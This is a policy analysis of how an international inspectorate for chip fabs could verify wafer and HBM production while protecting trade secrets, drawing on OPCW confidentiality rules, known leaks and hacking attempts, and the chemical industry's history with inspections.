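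The light's usefulness also depends on the question chosen. Suppose it turns red when the monthly yield is more than 2 points from a figure that the fab has stored in the machine, and honest yields vary with a standard deviation of 1 point. An honest fab would get a red light in about 5 percent of months, with a 43 percent chance of at least one in a year. A fab that diverted 200 wafers a month would get one in about 14 percent of months, so inspectors would have trouble telling the two apart. A light that turned red when a serial number failed to arrive would cause far fewer false alarms, because an honest fab rarely loses a wafer.

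After a red light, finding the cause may require looking at the hidden figures. The agreement could let the fab correct any typing error first, then have inspectors look only at the wafer concerned. They would learn much less from one wafer's yield than from a whole month's, though a fab with frequent errors would gradually reveal more.

Both sides would also have to trust the machine. The fab would fear that the machine secretly stored data, and the inspectors would fear that the fab had tampered with it. The inspectors could bring several identical machines and let the fab choose one at random to use and another to take apart. Even a machine that works properly can only compare the figures that people enter, so inspectors would still have to check some wafers by hand.

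### Spare cells and stacked memory

A memory plant has a higher yield than a logic fab, but it then loses more dies when it stacks them. DRAM makers build spare rows and columns of cells into each die and use them to replace faulty ones found in testing.

About 579 HBM memory dies of 110 square millimetres, an illustrative size, fit on a wafer. At the same 0.1 defects per square centimetre, 90 percent, or 519, would work without repairs. If spares could fix four out of five defects, 98 percent, or 566, would work.

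At this higher yield, missing wafers are easier to notice. Diverting 200 of 10,000 wafers would lower the apparent yield by about 2 points, compared with 0.9 points at the logic fab. But a dishonest plant could claim that its repairs failed more often than they did. If it reported a yield of 90 percent when the true figure was 98, it could keep about 48 dies from every wafer. Over 10,000 wafers, it would have enough dies to start about 40,000 stacks of twelve.

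The stacking figures leave more room to cheat. Ten thousand wafers would supply good dies for about 472,000 stacks. About 418,000 of those stacks would work if each die joined successfully 99 percent of the time, and 370,000 would work at 98 percent. A one-point error in the per-die success rate would therefore change the result by 48,000 stacks, enough memory for 9,600 H100s, while the 200 diverted wafers would account for only about 8,400.

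Each stack needs one base die, the chip at the bottom, so inspectors could check the number of stacks against the number of base dies. SK hynix buys the base dies for HBM4, a recent generation of the memory, from TSMC, whose delivery records would show how many stacks SK hynix could have started. Inspectors who also knew how many stacks worked could calculate the stacking yield, so a memory maker would want a yes-or-no machine or separate teams for this comparison too.

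Even at 99 percent, about 54,000 stacks would fail, and inspectors would have to confirm that they had really failed. A stack with one bad layer may still have eleven good ones, and a state that wanted secret AI chips might accept memory with less capacity. The plant would have to let inspectors retest some of the failed stacks and watch the rest being destroyed.

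## Guarding what inspectors learn

Sealed machines and separate teams can limit what inspectors learn about a fab's yield, but inspectors who count wafers will still know the total. The CWC's annex on confidentiality governs how such information is handled. The annex has the same legal force as the treaty's main articles, according to the U.S. government's *Article-by-Article Analysis of the Convention*. A longer OPCW policy turns the annex into procedures for the organization's staff.

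### What leaves the plant

Under the OPCW's *Annex on the Protection of Confidential Information*, inspectors may ask only for what they need to check compliance, and must take away as little of it as possible. Plans and photographs that they need only at one site can stay locked up there. Their report may contain only facts relevant to the treaty, and they may not make notes on anything else they happen to see, so an inspector who notices a price list on a manager's desk, for example, should not write down the prices.

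Under the policy in OPCW (2017), if a government considers something confidential and hasn't received a copy of it, inspectors can't take it off the site without that government's consent. The rule covers instruments and clothing too, because dust on a sleeve can show what a plant handles. Inspectors may have to clean their equipment, change their clothes or leave behind a part that has stored data. Visitors to a fab already hand back their cleanroom suits, so a chip maker would worry mainly about data stored in measuring instruments.

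The OPCW sorts confidential information into three levels. The last column shows how a fab inspectorate might use them.

| Level | Harm a leak could do | Examples at the OPCW | Fab equivalent (illustration) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Restricted | Some harm to a company, a government or the treaty | General reports on inspections, routine letters | List of sites, process class |
| Protected | Substantial damage | Inspection reports, facility agreements, plans for coming visits | Inspection reports, camera positions |
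| Highly Protected | Serious damage | Process diagrams, site photographs, sample results, customers and the amounts they buy | Yields, exact wafer counts, customers' volumes |

The government that supplies information chooses its confidentiality level. If it doesn't choose one during an inspection, the inspectors must treat anything sensitive as Highly Protected. The classification lasts indefinitely unless the government sets an end date, and the OPCW can't lower it without the government's written consent. A company has none of these rights and must act through its country's National Authority.

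### Who may read it

OPCW staff of any rank can see confidential information only if their job requires it, and for Highly Protected material they need written permission in each case. The OPCW records who opened a file, with the date and time, and numbers any copies. Where it can, it stores information on plants under codes instead of names. An internal oversight office checks the system independently of the staff who run it.

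The rules for governments are looser. A document's label sets how carefully it must be handled, but not who may read it. Other member states are entitled to the information they need to judge whether a country is complying, including its declarations, but they can't ask for an individual plant's tonnage. They must protect what they receive at least as well as comparable secrets of their own. On request, they must tell the OPCW how they handle it and who has received it. The OPCW can't check their answers, because it has no power to search a ministry's files.

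A routine inspection report goes to the inspected government, the company and the OPCW staff who need it, while other governments receive only general results. The final report of a challenge inspection goes to every member state, but the inspected country can first ask the OPCW to withhold secrets unrelated to chemical weapons.

### Refusing inspectors, and keeping them quiet

The OPCW sends each government the names of the inspectors it proposes to use in its country. The government has 30 days to refuse any of them in writing and needn't give a reason. It can also object later to someone it has accepted, but the objection takes effect only after another 30 days. Once the OPCW has announced an inspection, the government can't remove anyone from that team, so it can't delay a visit by rejecting inspectors one at a time. If refusals leave the OPCW with too few inspectors, the Director-General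 can take the matter to the Executive Council.

Every employee signs a secrecy agreement that expires five years after they leave, but the annex forbids former staff to disclose secrets and sets no end date. An inspector who sold a process diagram six years after leaving would break the treaty's rule but perhaps not the agreement, which could weaken a lawsuit. The annex does not restrict where former inspectors may work.

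### After a leak

The Director-General must open an investigation if there are enough signs of a breach, or if a member state alleges one. The OPCW's definition of a breach includes disclosures that are accidental or harmless. Careless handling that creates a clear risk of disclosure is also a violation. During the investigation, the Director-General can suspend staff members or cut off their access to files. If the investigation takes more than three months, the people entitled to the full report, except the suspects, normally get an interim one.

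The OPCW itself can punish a former staff member only with a written censure, a ban on working there again, and the loss of benefits such as staff savings fund money. A court could impose heavier penalties, but inspectors have immunity for what they did on the job. The Director-General can waive that immunity only for a serious breach of confidentiality that caused damage, after establishing who was responsible. The person can appeal.

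Even after an inspector's immunity is waived, some country has to prosecute. In 1995 a working group of the OPCW Preparatory Commission, the body that prepared for the treaty's entry into force, wanted governments to re-examine how their courts could try such an inspector. The policy the OPCW adopted left each government to decide, case by case, whether its law applied. Britain's Chemical Weapons Act 1996 makes unauthorised disclosure of business information obtained under the act a crime punishable by up to two years in prison. If the inspector has moved to a country outside the treaty, the OPCW can only try to persuade that country to act.

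The Director-General is responsible for the confidentiality system and for investigating its failures, and might therefore prefer not to find any. A government that disagrees with the findings can go to the Confidentiality Commission, which has 20 members, four from each of the treaty's five regions, chosen from government nominees. The Commission tries mediation first and, if that fails, writes a report with non-binding recommendations. Two governments in dispute can agree in advance to accept a binding decision. The Commission held its 27th annual meeting in October 2025, according to OPCW's *Twenty Seventh Annual Meeting of the Confidentiality Commission* (2025), but it has no publicly known history of settling disputes.

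### Who would compensate the company

Under the annex, the OPCW is not liable for breaches by its staff, which rules out the most obvious source of compensation. The OPCW's policy also sets no compensation and leaves the question to member states. In most countries, a company would have to sue under ordinary law, and a suit against an inspector with immunity would be unlikely to succeed.

American law gives companies more help. The 1998 act that implemented the treaty lets a company sue the United States government if an OPCW inspector discloses or takes its confidential information without permission. Once the company presents evidence that this happened, the government has to disprove it. This helps because a company can rarely prove which of the people who knew a secret passed it on.

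A fab inspectorate couldn't easily accept liability for leaks. Prosecutors' estimate of Samsung's losses from the CXMT leak in a single year is roughly 40 times the OPCW's annual budget. Governments would have to guarantee the money, and they might hesitate to pay for leaks by inspectors whom other countries had chosen. Compensation also wouldn't restore Samsung's lead.

### The leaks that became public

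Each year the Director-General must report to member states on lost documents, alleged breaches and the action taken. The report must summarize each breach investigation without the confidential details. So if the OPCW confirmed that an inspector had leaked a company's secret, member states should hear about it, though they might not learn the company's name. Nobody has publicly shown that an OPCW inspection gave away a firm's trade secrets.

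The best-known breach concerned Syria. In April 2018 an attack on the town of Douma killed 43 people, and in March 2019 the OPCW reported reasonable grounds to believe that the attackers had used a toxic chemical, probably chlorine. Two months later an internal assessment leaked online. It argued that someone had probably placed the gas cylinders found in Douma by hand, which contradicted the view that an aircraft had dropped them. WikiLeaks later published internal emails.

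An investigation ordered by Fernando Arias, then Director-General, found in February 2020 that two former inspectors had broken their confidentiality obligations. Their supporters call them whistleblowers whose doubts the OPCW ignored, but Arias rejected that description. In 2023 another OPCW team concluded that a Syrian air force helicopter had dropped the cylinders.

This case provides little evidence of how well the OPCW protects companies' secrets. Someone who sold a catalyst recipe to a rival would try to keep the sale hidden, unlike people who leak documents to change a public debate. The investigation did show that the OPCW will pursue former staff, at least when a leak embarrasses it.

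### Attacks from outside

Spies can also target the OPCW's computers without an inspector's help. On 10 April 2018 four officers of the GRU, Russia's military intelligence service, arrived in the Netherlands on diplomatic passports. They parked a hire car at a hotel beside the OPCW's headquarters. The boot held an antenna and equipment for intercepting Wi-Fi logins. Dutch intelligence officers stopped them on 13 April and put them on a flight home. At the time, the OPCW was dealing with Douma and the Salisbury poisoning, which Britain blamed on Russia. Russia denied that the men were spying.

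The men had also planned to travel on to Switzerland, where a laboratory at Spiez analyses samples for the OPCW. An inspectorate that sends samples to outside laboratories has to worry about security at every one of them. Designated laboratories sign secrecy agreements, but these offer little protection against a foreign intelligence service.

Attempts to hack the OPCW continue. In March 2026 it reported that it had blocked more than 17,000 suspicious emails since the previous council session, as well as an advanced malware campaign. It said such campaigns could give attackers control of its systems or access to confidential information. A violent group also forced its way into the OPCW's building in December 2021, and the organisation planned to start a €6 million upgrade of the fence, gates and alarms at the end of 2026.

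Neither the Wi-Fi operation nor the malware campaign is known to have reached company data. Russia was probably interested in the poisoning cases in 2018, but an intruder who got far enough into the network might also have found industrial files.

### How much the silence proves

The absence of known industrial leaks is some evidence that leaks are rare. The OPCW carried out about 4,960 industry inspections up to the end of 2025. If each had the same independent chance of causing a leak, and every leak came to light, a leak rate above about 0.06 percent would give less than a 5 percent chance of seeing no leaks. That limit is 3 divided by the number of inspections, a standard rule of thumb for events that haven't happened yet.

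But if only one leak in ten came to light, the limit would be 0.6 percent. For a fab inspectorate making 210 visits a year, the lower limit allows up to one leak every eight years, and the higher limit allows more than one a year. The true rates could be far lower. The calculation only shows how much the limit depends on the share of leaks discovered, which nobody knows.

That share is probably low. South Korean investigators built the Samsung case on Park's notes and on CXMT's unusually fast progress. A rival that learned one useful setting from an inspector might solve a problem a few months sooner, and the victim would assume the rival had good engineers. Chemical companies also have many other possible sources of leaks to suspect, since customers, contractors and former employees know a lot about their plants.

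The OPCW's record also comes mostly from short visits to plants making ordinary products. A company that makes a common solvent may have few secrets worth stealing, and inspectors at such plants never learn the exact output. The 60 or so Schedule 1 and Schedule 2 inspections in 2025 are a better comparison, but they are fewer, and the companies inspected still don't reveal anything as valuable as a leading-edge chip process.

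### Why a fab would be harder to protect

If stacking yields leaked from one of the three big HBM makers (SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron), the other two would be obvious buyers, because their engineers would understand the figures at once. A stray figure from a chemical plant might interest no one, since few readers would know what it means.

Governments also want these secrets. Washington and Beijing both treat leading-edge chip production as a matter of national security, so rules like the CWC's would give the information to some of the people with most to gain from misusing it. The parties could limit this by giving other governments only a finding on each site and the broad ranges from its declaration. Even then, an inspector might pass information home. In 1999 American officials acknowledged that their spies had worked under cover in United Nations teams searching Iraq for banned weapons.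 China's National Intelligence Law, passed in 2017, requires citizens to support the state's intelligence work. The CWC forbids inspectors to take instructions from any government, but an inspector with family at home may find an unofficial request hard to refuse.

The right to refuse inspectors would be essential, and governments would use it heavily. Suppose the inspectorate had twelve process engineers, four from the United States, four from China, two from South Korea and two from Europe. Taiwan might refuse the Chinese and South Koreans, leaving six. Suppose also that nobody could inspect their own country. If China refused the Americans, and refused the South Koreans because they might have worked for Samsung, only the two Europeans could inspect Chinese fabs. Those two would learn a great deal about every Chinese plant, which would make them more valuable to anyone who wanted to recruit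 them.

Taiwan might not be a full party to a chip agreement, just as it is not a party to the CWC. Under the CWC, only a member state can refuse an inspector, classify a document or report a suspected leak. If Taiwan took part in a chip agreement through a three-way arrangement, it would need these rights in its own name, or TSMC would have to rely on Washington to defend its secrets.

The five-year secrecy agreement might cover the most valuable period of a leading-edge process, since a new generation arrives every two or three years. But it would not protect everything, because companies that are catching up also want older processes, such as the 20-nanometre memory technology in the Samsung copy-plant case. A fab treaty should probably make the duty last for life and ban inspectors from working for a chip maker or toolmaker for some years after they leave. The ban would make recruitment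 harder for an inspectorate that already struggles to match the industry's salaries, and the inspectorate would have to pay inspectors for accepting it.

A lifelong duty still needs a court to enforce it. An engineer who went home to a country that had benefited from the leak might never face trial. In the Samsung case, Park is still at large. The inspectorate could withhold the engineer's pension, but a company that wanted the engineer badly enough could easily make up the loss.

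### An archive at headquarters, or only a conclusion

A fab inspectorate could follow the OPCW and send its findings to a headquarters. Analysts there could compare a fab's wafers with those reaching the packaging plant, notice a slow change over several years, check an inspector's work and return to old records when new evidence appeared. They could also work through more material than an inspector could use during a visit. In January 2026, Syria handed over 34 boxes of documents containing more than 50,000 pages, and OPCW staff scanned them all for analysis.

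The archive would also hold both the wafer and processor counts, which separate teams had kept apart, so anyone who could read both could work out the yield. The OPCW's policy calls for a higher classification when combined information is more sensitive than its sources. Staff would then protect the combined result more carefully, but an intruder could still combine the two counts.

Break-ins would also do more damage. If an intruder had a 2 percent chance of getting into the archive each year (an invented figure), the chance of at least one break-in over ten years would be about 18 percent, and a single break-in could expose all 30 sites.

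Alternatively, inspectors could take nothing out of a fab except a conclusion, such as "the wafer records are consistent". The CWC already allows something similar for sensitive papers, which inspectors can read on site and leave there. Keeping the records at the fab adds little risk, because a thief who broke in to steal them would find the recipes there too.

But if inspectors reported only their conclusion, nobody outside the fab could check it. A bribed inspector could approve false records, and a government could dismiss a finding against it as the inspectors' mistake. In the Douma dispute, outsiders could at least argue over documents and photographs, but here they would have only the inspectors' word against the government's.

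A compromise would keep the records at the fab, in a store that both sides seal, and let inspectors take away a hash of each file, which is a short string calculated from its contents. Even a small change to the file gives a different string, and nobody can recover the contents from it. In a dispute, a second team could open the store, recalculate the hashes and see whether anyone had altered the records.

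Short files would need extra protection. If a file contained only the monthly yield to a tenth of a percentage point, there would be 1,001 possible values, and a spy could calculate the hash of each until one matched. The fab would add a long random number to every file and keep that number in the sealed store, so the spy would have too many combinations to try.

Hashes can't show that a record was true when the fab wrote it, so inspectors would still need to count some wafers themselves. They would also need access to the stored records to check them against the hashes. If a government ended its cooperation, as Iran did when it withheld its camera recordings, it would keep all the records and the inspectorate would have only the hashes.

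## How industry came to accept inspection, and where it refused

Many of the CWC's rules on trade secrets exist because chemical companies asked for them. Their representatives followed the negotiations for more than a decade, and in 1997 the main American trade association urged the Senate to approve a treaty that would bring foreign inspectors into its members' plants. American drug companies opposed a similar plan for biological weapons, and the United States rejected it in 2001.

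### How chemical companies changed sides

After the First World War, American chemical companies lobbied the Senate against ratifying the 1925 Geneva Protocol, which banned the use of chemical weapons. The United States ratified it only in 1975. The Office of Technology Assessment's *The Chemical Weapons Convention* (1993), a study for Congress, links the industry's change of mind to the Vietnam War, when public anger over napalm and the herbicide Agent Orange convinced companies that military work could ruin their reputations.

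The Chemical Manufacturers Association, whose 180 members owned more than 90 percent of American production capacity, began supporting a ban on chemical weapons in 1978. Its members no longer made such weapons, so a ban would cost them no sales, and opposing one would look terrible. They also preferred to help write the treaty rather than have governments present them with a finished text. From 1987, executives from ten large companies met regularly with American officials to discuss the negotiations.

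In September 1989, Australia hosted negotiators and chemical companies at a conference in Canberra, with about 400 delegates from more than 60 countries. The companies represented made about 95 percent of the world's chemicals. Big producers had been divided over inspections, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Chemical Makers Back Effort on Arms*. In Canberra they promised to work with governments towards a global ban. Iran and Iraq, both accused of using chemical weapons in their recent war, joined the agreement too, so the promise alone proved little. The regular meetings that followed between industry experts and negotiators in Geneva mattered more.

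In June 1991, the American association and its foreign counterparts made a surprising proposal to open every plant capable of making weapon agents to random inspections, provided the rules protected legitimate business. The draft treaty concentrated on plants that handled listed chemicals, most of them in Western countries. The change would spread the burden among more countries and make it harder for a government to hide weapons work in an ordinary plant. The industry also hoped that routine inspections would make challenge inspections of companies rarer, since a challenge would suggest that the company had broken the treaty.

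The negotiators accepted much of the proposal, and OCPFs now receive most of the OPCW's industry inspections. Some of the resistance came from governments rather than companies. The American government first favoured the wider version but backed away because it would have exposed some sensitive military sites, and some developing countries wanted to protect their young chemical industries.

Industry experts also won limits on what inspectors could learn, including restrictions on sample analysis, and the confidentiality annex grew out of their suggestions.

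### What the trial inspections tested

While diplomats worked on the text, governments tested it in their own plants. By 1993 they had held more than 200 national trial inspections, according to the Office of Technology Assessment. One trial used the draft of September 1988 and was reported to the Conference on Disarmament, the Geneva forum that negotiated the treaty. Its organisers wanted to know whether inspectors could establish, without damaging the company's legitimate interests, that a civilian plant was making no weapons.

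The first American trial inspection took place in February 1989 at an Akzo plant in West Virginia that made a possible nerve agent precursor. The company spent about 100 hours of staff time and $10,000 preparing. Its representatives warned that real inspections by foreigners might cost a different amount.

The second trial, in March 1990, was at the Alcolac plant in Baltimore, which made thiodiglycol. The participants rehearsed the whole sequence, including a declaration, a first visit, a facility agreement and a routine inspection. The company put a locked container on site for documents that inspectors would need again. The inspectors took away some calculations and sketches for their report, but no confidential drawings or operating procedures.

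The third trial, in September 1990, came closest to testing the industry's main fear. It simulated a challenge inspection with managed access at a Monsanto plant in Luling, Louisiana, which made a phosphorus-based herbicide. The organisers put a Monsanto chemical engineer who didn't know the plant on the team and told him to act as a spy. He spent two and a half days looking at the equipment and reading plant records, and worked out enough about the process to save a competitor significant development time and money.

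The Office of Technology Assessment thought this might be a worst case. The engineer had no inspection duties to distract him, and his escorts watched him less closely than they watched the others. But a real spy might have more training and a list of questions from a rival company. The trial also didn't compare him with someone who had only patents and other public information, so it couldn't show how much of the engineer's knowledge came from the visit.

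The Office says the trials helped refine the treaty's procedures, but it doesn't link any one trial to a change in the text, and such links are hard to trace. Some final provisions closely match methods the trials used. The confidentiality annex lets plans and photographs stay locked up at the site, as in the trial at Alcolac, and the challenge inspection rules allow managed access, as in the trial at Luling.

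British officials contributed random selective access, the sampling method that UKNA still describes to companies. Cooper (1990) explained the idea in *Inspections on Request* while advising the British delegation in Geneva.

### What companies and lawyers feared

The Office of Technology Assessment reported in 1993 that companies feared espionage most. Inspectors might come from rival countries or have worked for competitors, and they could learn from a pressure gauge, a supplier's label or the arrangement of pipes. Small specialist firms were especially vulnerable because some depended on knowing how to run a single type of reaction better than anyone else.

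The Office nevertheless concluded that inspections would probably add only slightly to the existing danger. In a 1992 survey, eight of the 11 chemical companies that replied had already faced attempts to steal their information. Targeted companies may have been more likely to reply, so the true share was probably lower. The Office expected foreign companies to find it easier to bribe an employee than to place a spy on the right inspection team. The thefts from TSMC and Samsung, which relied on current or former staff, fit that expectation.

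| Expectation in the 1990s | What happened |
|---|---|
| Inspectors would leak trade secrets | No industrial leak is publicly known, though companies might not notice one |
| Companies would go to court to keep inspectors out | No American company is publicly known to have done so successfully |
| Teams would have 6 to 10 people | They usually have two to four |
| The OPCW might never inspect OCPFs | They received 130 of its 200 industry inspections in 2025 |

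The last expectation comes from a law firm's 1997 advice to clients, published as FindLaw's *The Chemical Weapons Convention*. The firm also warned companies about criminal penalties, trade limits and the cost of preparing declarations, but it considered the most troublesome parts of the treaty to be intrusive visits by foreigners and the loss of trade secrets.

The legal problem was the Fourth Amendment to the US Constitution, which protects people and companies from unreasonable searches. Courts normally expect the government to get a warrant by showing probable cause, or good reason to think a search will find evidence of a crime. Routine inspections are not based on suspicion, so officials would have no such reason to give.

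The Supreme Court had allowed two ways around this. In a 1981 case about mines, it let safety inspectors enter without a warrant because the industry was dangerous and the law required regular visits, but it warned that visits must not be so rare and unpredictable that owners don't expect them. The OPCW's draw, which reaches about 3 percent of OCPFs a year, might fail that test. In a 1978 case about workplace safety, the Court said that inspectors could get an "administrative" warrant if an owner refused entry. They would have to show that they had chosen the business under a neutral plan, but not that they suspected a crime.

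Under the law Congress passed in 1998 to implement the convention, officials first ask for the company's consent to a routine inspection and, if it refuses, apply for an administrative warrant. A challenge inspection without consent requires a criminal warrant, and obtaining one could force the accusing country to reveal secret intelligence. The law also lets the president refuse a challenge inspection. Supporters of the treaty objected that this power broke one of the treaty's basic principles and gave other governments an excuse to do the same, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Chemical Weapons Convention* (2003).

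Congress and the administration caused the delay that the Office had feared would come from lawsuits. The treaty came into force in April 1997, but the United States didn't complete its rules for companies until the end of 1999, and inspections of its commercial plants began only in 2000. Until then, inspectors visited companies in other countries but not their American competitors.

For fabs in the United States, frequent visits might be easier to defend in court than choosing plants at random. If a law required seven visits a year to every leading plant, owners would know that inspectors were coming, even if the dates stayed secret. The government would still have to convince a court that chip making is a closely regulated industry, or get warrants.

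### What the companies got in return

The treaty's trade rules gave chemical companies a commercial reason to want their country to join. Members can't sell Schedule 1 chemicals to non-members, and since 2000 they have also had to stop nearly all trade with them in Schedule 2 chemicals. Before the Senate vote in April 1997, the Chemical Manufacturers Association said that staying out could cost American companies up to $600 million a year in exports. Opponents disputed the figure, and the association had a reason to choose a high one, but a company in a non-member country would lose customers.

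Companies also hoped that governments would relax other export controls. The United States and the other members of the Australia Group, which coordinates controls on chemical exports, restricted sales of equipment and ingredients to many countries. In 1993 the Office of Technology Assessment thought that treaty members might eventually face fewer restrictions, but that American controls could last at least another decade. The Australia Group still operates, so companies gained less than they had hoped.

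The gain in reputation is harder to measure. An inspected company could say that an international body had checked its plant, and the industry no longer had to explain why it opposed a ban on poison gas. In return, most companies had to file a form each year and accept a small chance of a one-day visit.

### The biological inspection plan that failed

The 1972 Biological Weapons Convention bans biological weapons but has no inspectors. The Ad Hoc Group of Governmental Experts' *Report* (1993) listed 21 measures that governments might use to verify compliance. In 1995 governments began negotiating a protocol, an additional agreement that would make the checks binding. By 2001 the chairman had a complete draft that provided for declarations, visits to declared sites and investigations of suspected violations.

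The random visits in that draft were less intrusive than the chemical inspections. Up to four people would come for two days with two weeks' notice, and the host government would decide how much they saw. On 25 July 2001, the American negotiator, Donald Mahley, told the other governments that the United States couldn't support the text, even with changes, and the talks collapsed.

The Pharmaceutical Research and Manufacturers of America, the main American drug industry group, had opposed random visits for years, though it was more willing to accept investigations of a specific accusation. It objected partly because a drug company's most valuable secret can be a living microbe. A thief can grow more of a production strain from a few stolen cells, but would still have to work out how to make more of a chemical catalyst after stealing a speck of it. Companies also feared that the public would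 see even a random visit as a sign of suspicion.

Washington also said that the protocol would not catch cheats, would endanger American research on defences against biological weapons, and would weaken export controls. Its doubts about catching cheats were technically sound. A government can grow a large amount of a pathogen from a tiny sample in ordinary fermenters, then sterilise the fermenters before inspectors arrive. Inspectors also can't do a useful material balance on something that multiplies.

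Analysts disagree about which reason mattered most. Alan Zelicoff, an American scientist who had advised the negotiators, argued in 2001 that the planned visits could not distinguish lawful work from weapons work. Mark Wheelis and Malcolm Dando, who study biological weapons, argued in 2003 that the government mainly wanted to keep its defence research secret. In September 2001 the *New York Times* revealed that American agencies had secretly built a germ factory from commercial parts and tested a copy of a Soviet germ bomb. The timing supports their view but doesn't prove it.

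The drug companies' opposition was probably not decisive on its own, since the draft already let governments protect their secrets. But it deprived the protocol of the kind of support the chemical industry had given the CWC. Thakur and Haru (2006) noted in *The Chemical Weapons Convention* that no later treaty had reached as far into private companies.

An earlier refusal is closer to the problem with fabs. During talks on the 1990 treaty limiting conventional forces in Europe, the United States wanted to monitor weapons production. Britain and France refused because the treaty covered only territory between the Atlantic and the Urals, so inspectors would have entered their factories but not those in the United States, Canada or the eastern Soviet Union (Greco 1991, *The Protection of Confidential Information Under the Projected Chemical Weapons Convention*).

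### How chip makers differ

The chemical industry solved a similar problem by suggesting that inspectors visit more plants in more countries. Fab inspectors could not spread the burden as widely because most leading-edge plants are in Taiwan and South Korea. An agreement negotiated mainly by the United States and China would send inspectors into those plants, and the Taiwanese and South Korean governments might well react as Britain and France did. Including American and Chinese fabs, and older plants in other countries, would reduce the imbalance but not remove it.

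Negotiations could be easier because fewer than ten companies make nearly all leading-edge logic and HBM. The industry also has a forum, the World Semiconductor Council, where trade associations from the United States, China, Taiwan, South Korea, Japan and Europe meet every year. In 1999 its members agreed to cut their emissions of certain greenhouse gases, and they have published combined figures on their progress. But combined emissions data don't reveal any one plant's yield. A single refusal from TSMC could also block a fab agreement, a power no chemical company had over the CWC.

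Governments also have closer ties to chip companies than Washington had to American chemical companies in 1989. Chinese state bodies own large stakes in SMIC, Taiwan's government owns about 6 percent of TSMC, and the US government acquired about a tenth of Intel in 2025. Taiwan and South Korea protect their companies' processes through national security laws. A trade association's promise would therefore mean little unless its members' governments agreed too. The inspecting states would also be rivals over the technology being inspected, whereas most plants in the CWC's routine inspection system made ordinary commercial chemicals.

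Chemical companies could condemn poison gas without giving up any business. AI chips are legal and profitable, and high-performance computing, the category that includes them, brought in more than half of TSMC's revenue in 2025. A cap on chip production would reduce sales, whereas the CWC doesn't limit how much phosgene a company can make for plastics. An agreement that counted chips without limiting production would be less of a burden, and chipmakers would have a stronger reason to accept it if it guaranteed them access to EUV scanners and other machines. Samsung and SK hynix accepted American reviews of their Chinese plants for a similar reason.

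### What a trial in an old fab could settle

Governments tested inspections before the CWC came into force, and they could test fab inspections in the same way. The following hypothetical design uses two plants, because governments would learn different things from a closed fab and a working one.

| Question | Mothballed fab | Older working fab |
|---|---|---|
| Can inspectors count the lithography machines and find a hidden one? | Yes, with other machines covered | Yes, but the plant may limit access |
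| Do visitors contaminate wafers? | No useful test | Compare particle counts and defects before, during and after a visit |
| Can inspectors account for every wafer? | No | Compare serial numbers, scrap and shipments |
| What could a spy learn? | Layout and equipment | Layout, equipment and some production data |
| What does a visit cost? | Staff time to prepare | Staff time, delayed wafers and scrap |

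The wafer test would show how often an honest fab loses track of wafers, which outsiders don't know. Tracking serial numbers works well only if that rate is low. If a plant normally couldn't account for five wafers in 10,000, the disappearance of 200 would stand out. If it normally lost track of 150, inspectors would have to investigate many innocent mistakes to find the same theft.

To measure detection, a separate team would secretly remove wafers in some trials and leave the records untouched in others, without telling the inspectors which was which. Catching three thefts out of three would show little, because an inspectorate that detects only 37 percent of thefts would still have a 5 percent chance of doing so. Catching ten out of ten would show with 95 percent confidence that the detection rate is above 74 percent. The trials without thefts would show how often inspectors accuse an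 innocent plant.

The spying test should improve on the one at Luling. Before the visit, the plant's engineers could seal a list of 50 facts they wanted to protect. One process engineer would try to discover them during the visit, under the same supervision as the other inspectors. A second, with similar experience, would try to discover them using only satellite pictures, patents and published studies of the plant's chips. If the visitor learned 18 of the facts and the other engineer 15, the visit would seem to have added about three. Several pairs would have to repeat the test, since one engineer might be better than the other.

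A trial in an old plant would probably make some tasks look too easy. The plant would have no EUV scanners or HBM stacking lines, and its yield would be high and steady, while yields on a new AI processor can change from month to month. A research centre such as Imec in Belgium could fill part of the gap. Imec has EUV equipment, and its staff already have to keep partners' information separate because it works with competing chip makers. Inspectors could practise checking scanners there, but not tracking tens of thousands of wafers, because Imec doesn't make chips in commercial volumes.

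The first trial inspections of fabs could use inspectors from the plant's own country, as most of the chemical trials did. Later trials would need foreign inspectors, including Chinese engineers in an American fab and Americans in a Chinese one, because companies would behave differently in front of a rival. Those visits would require permission well in advance. In 1993, some foreign nationals needed an American export licence to inspect a chemical plant, and getting one could take six months.
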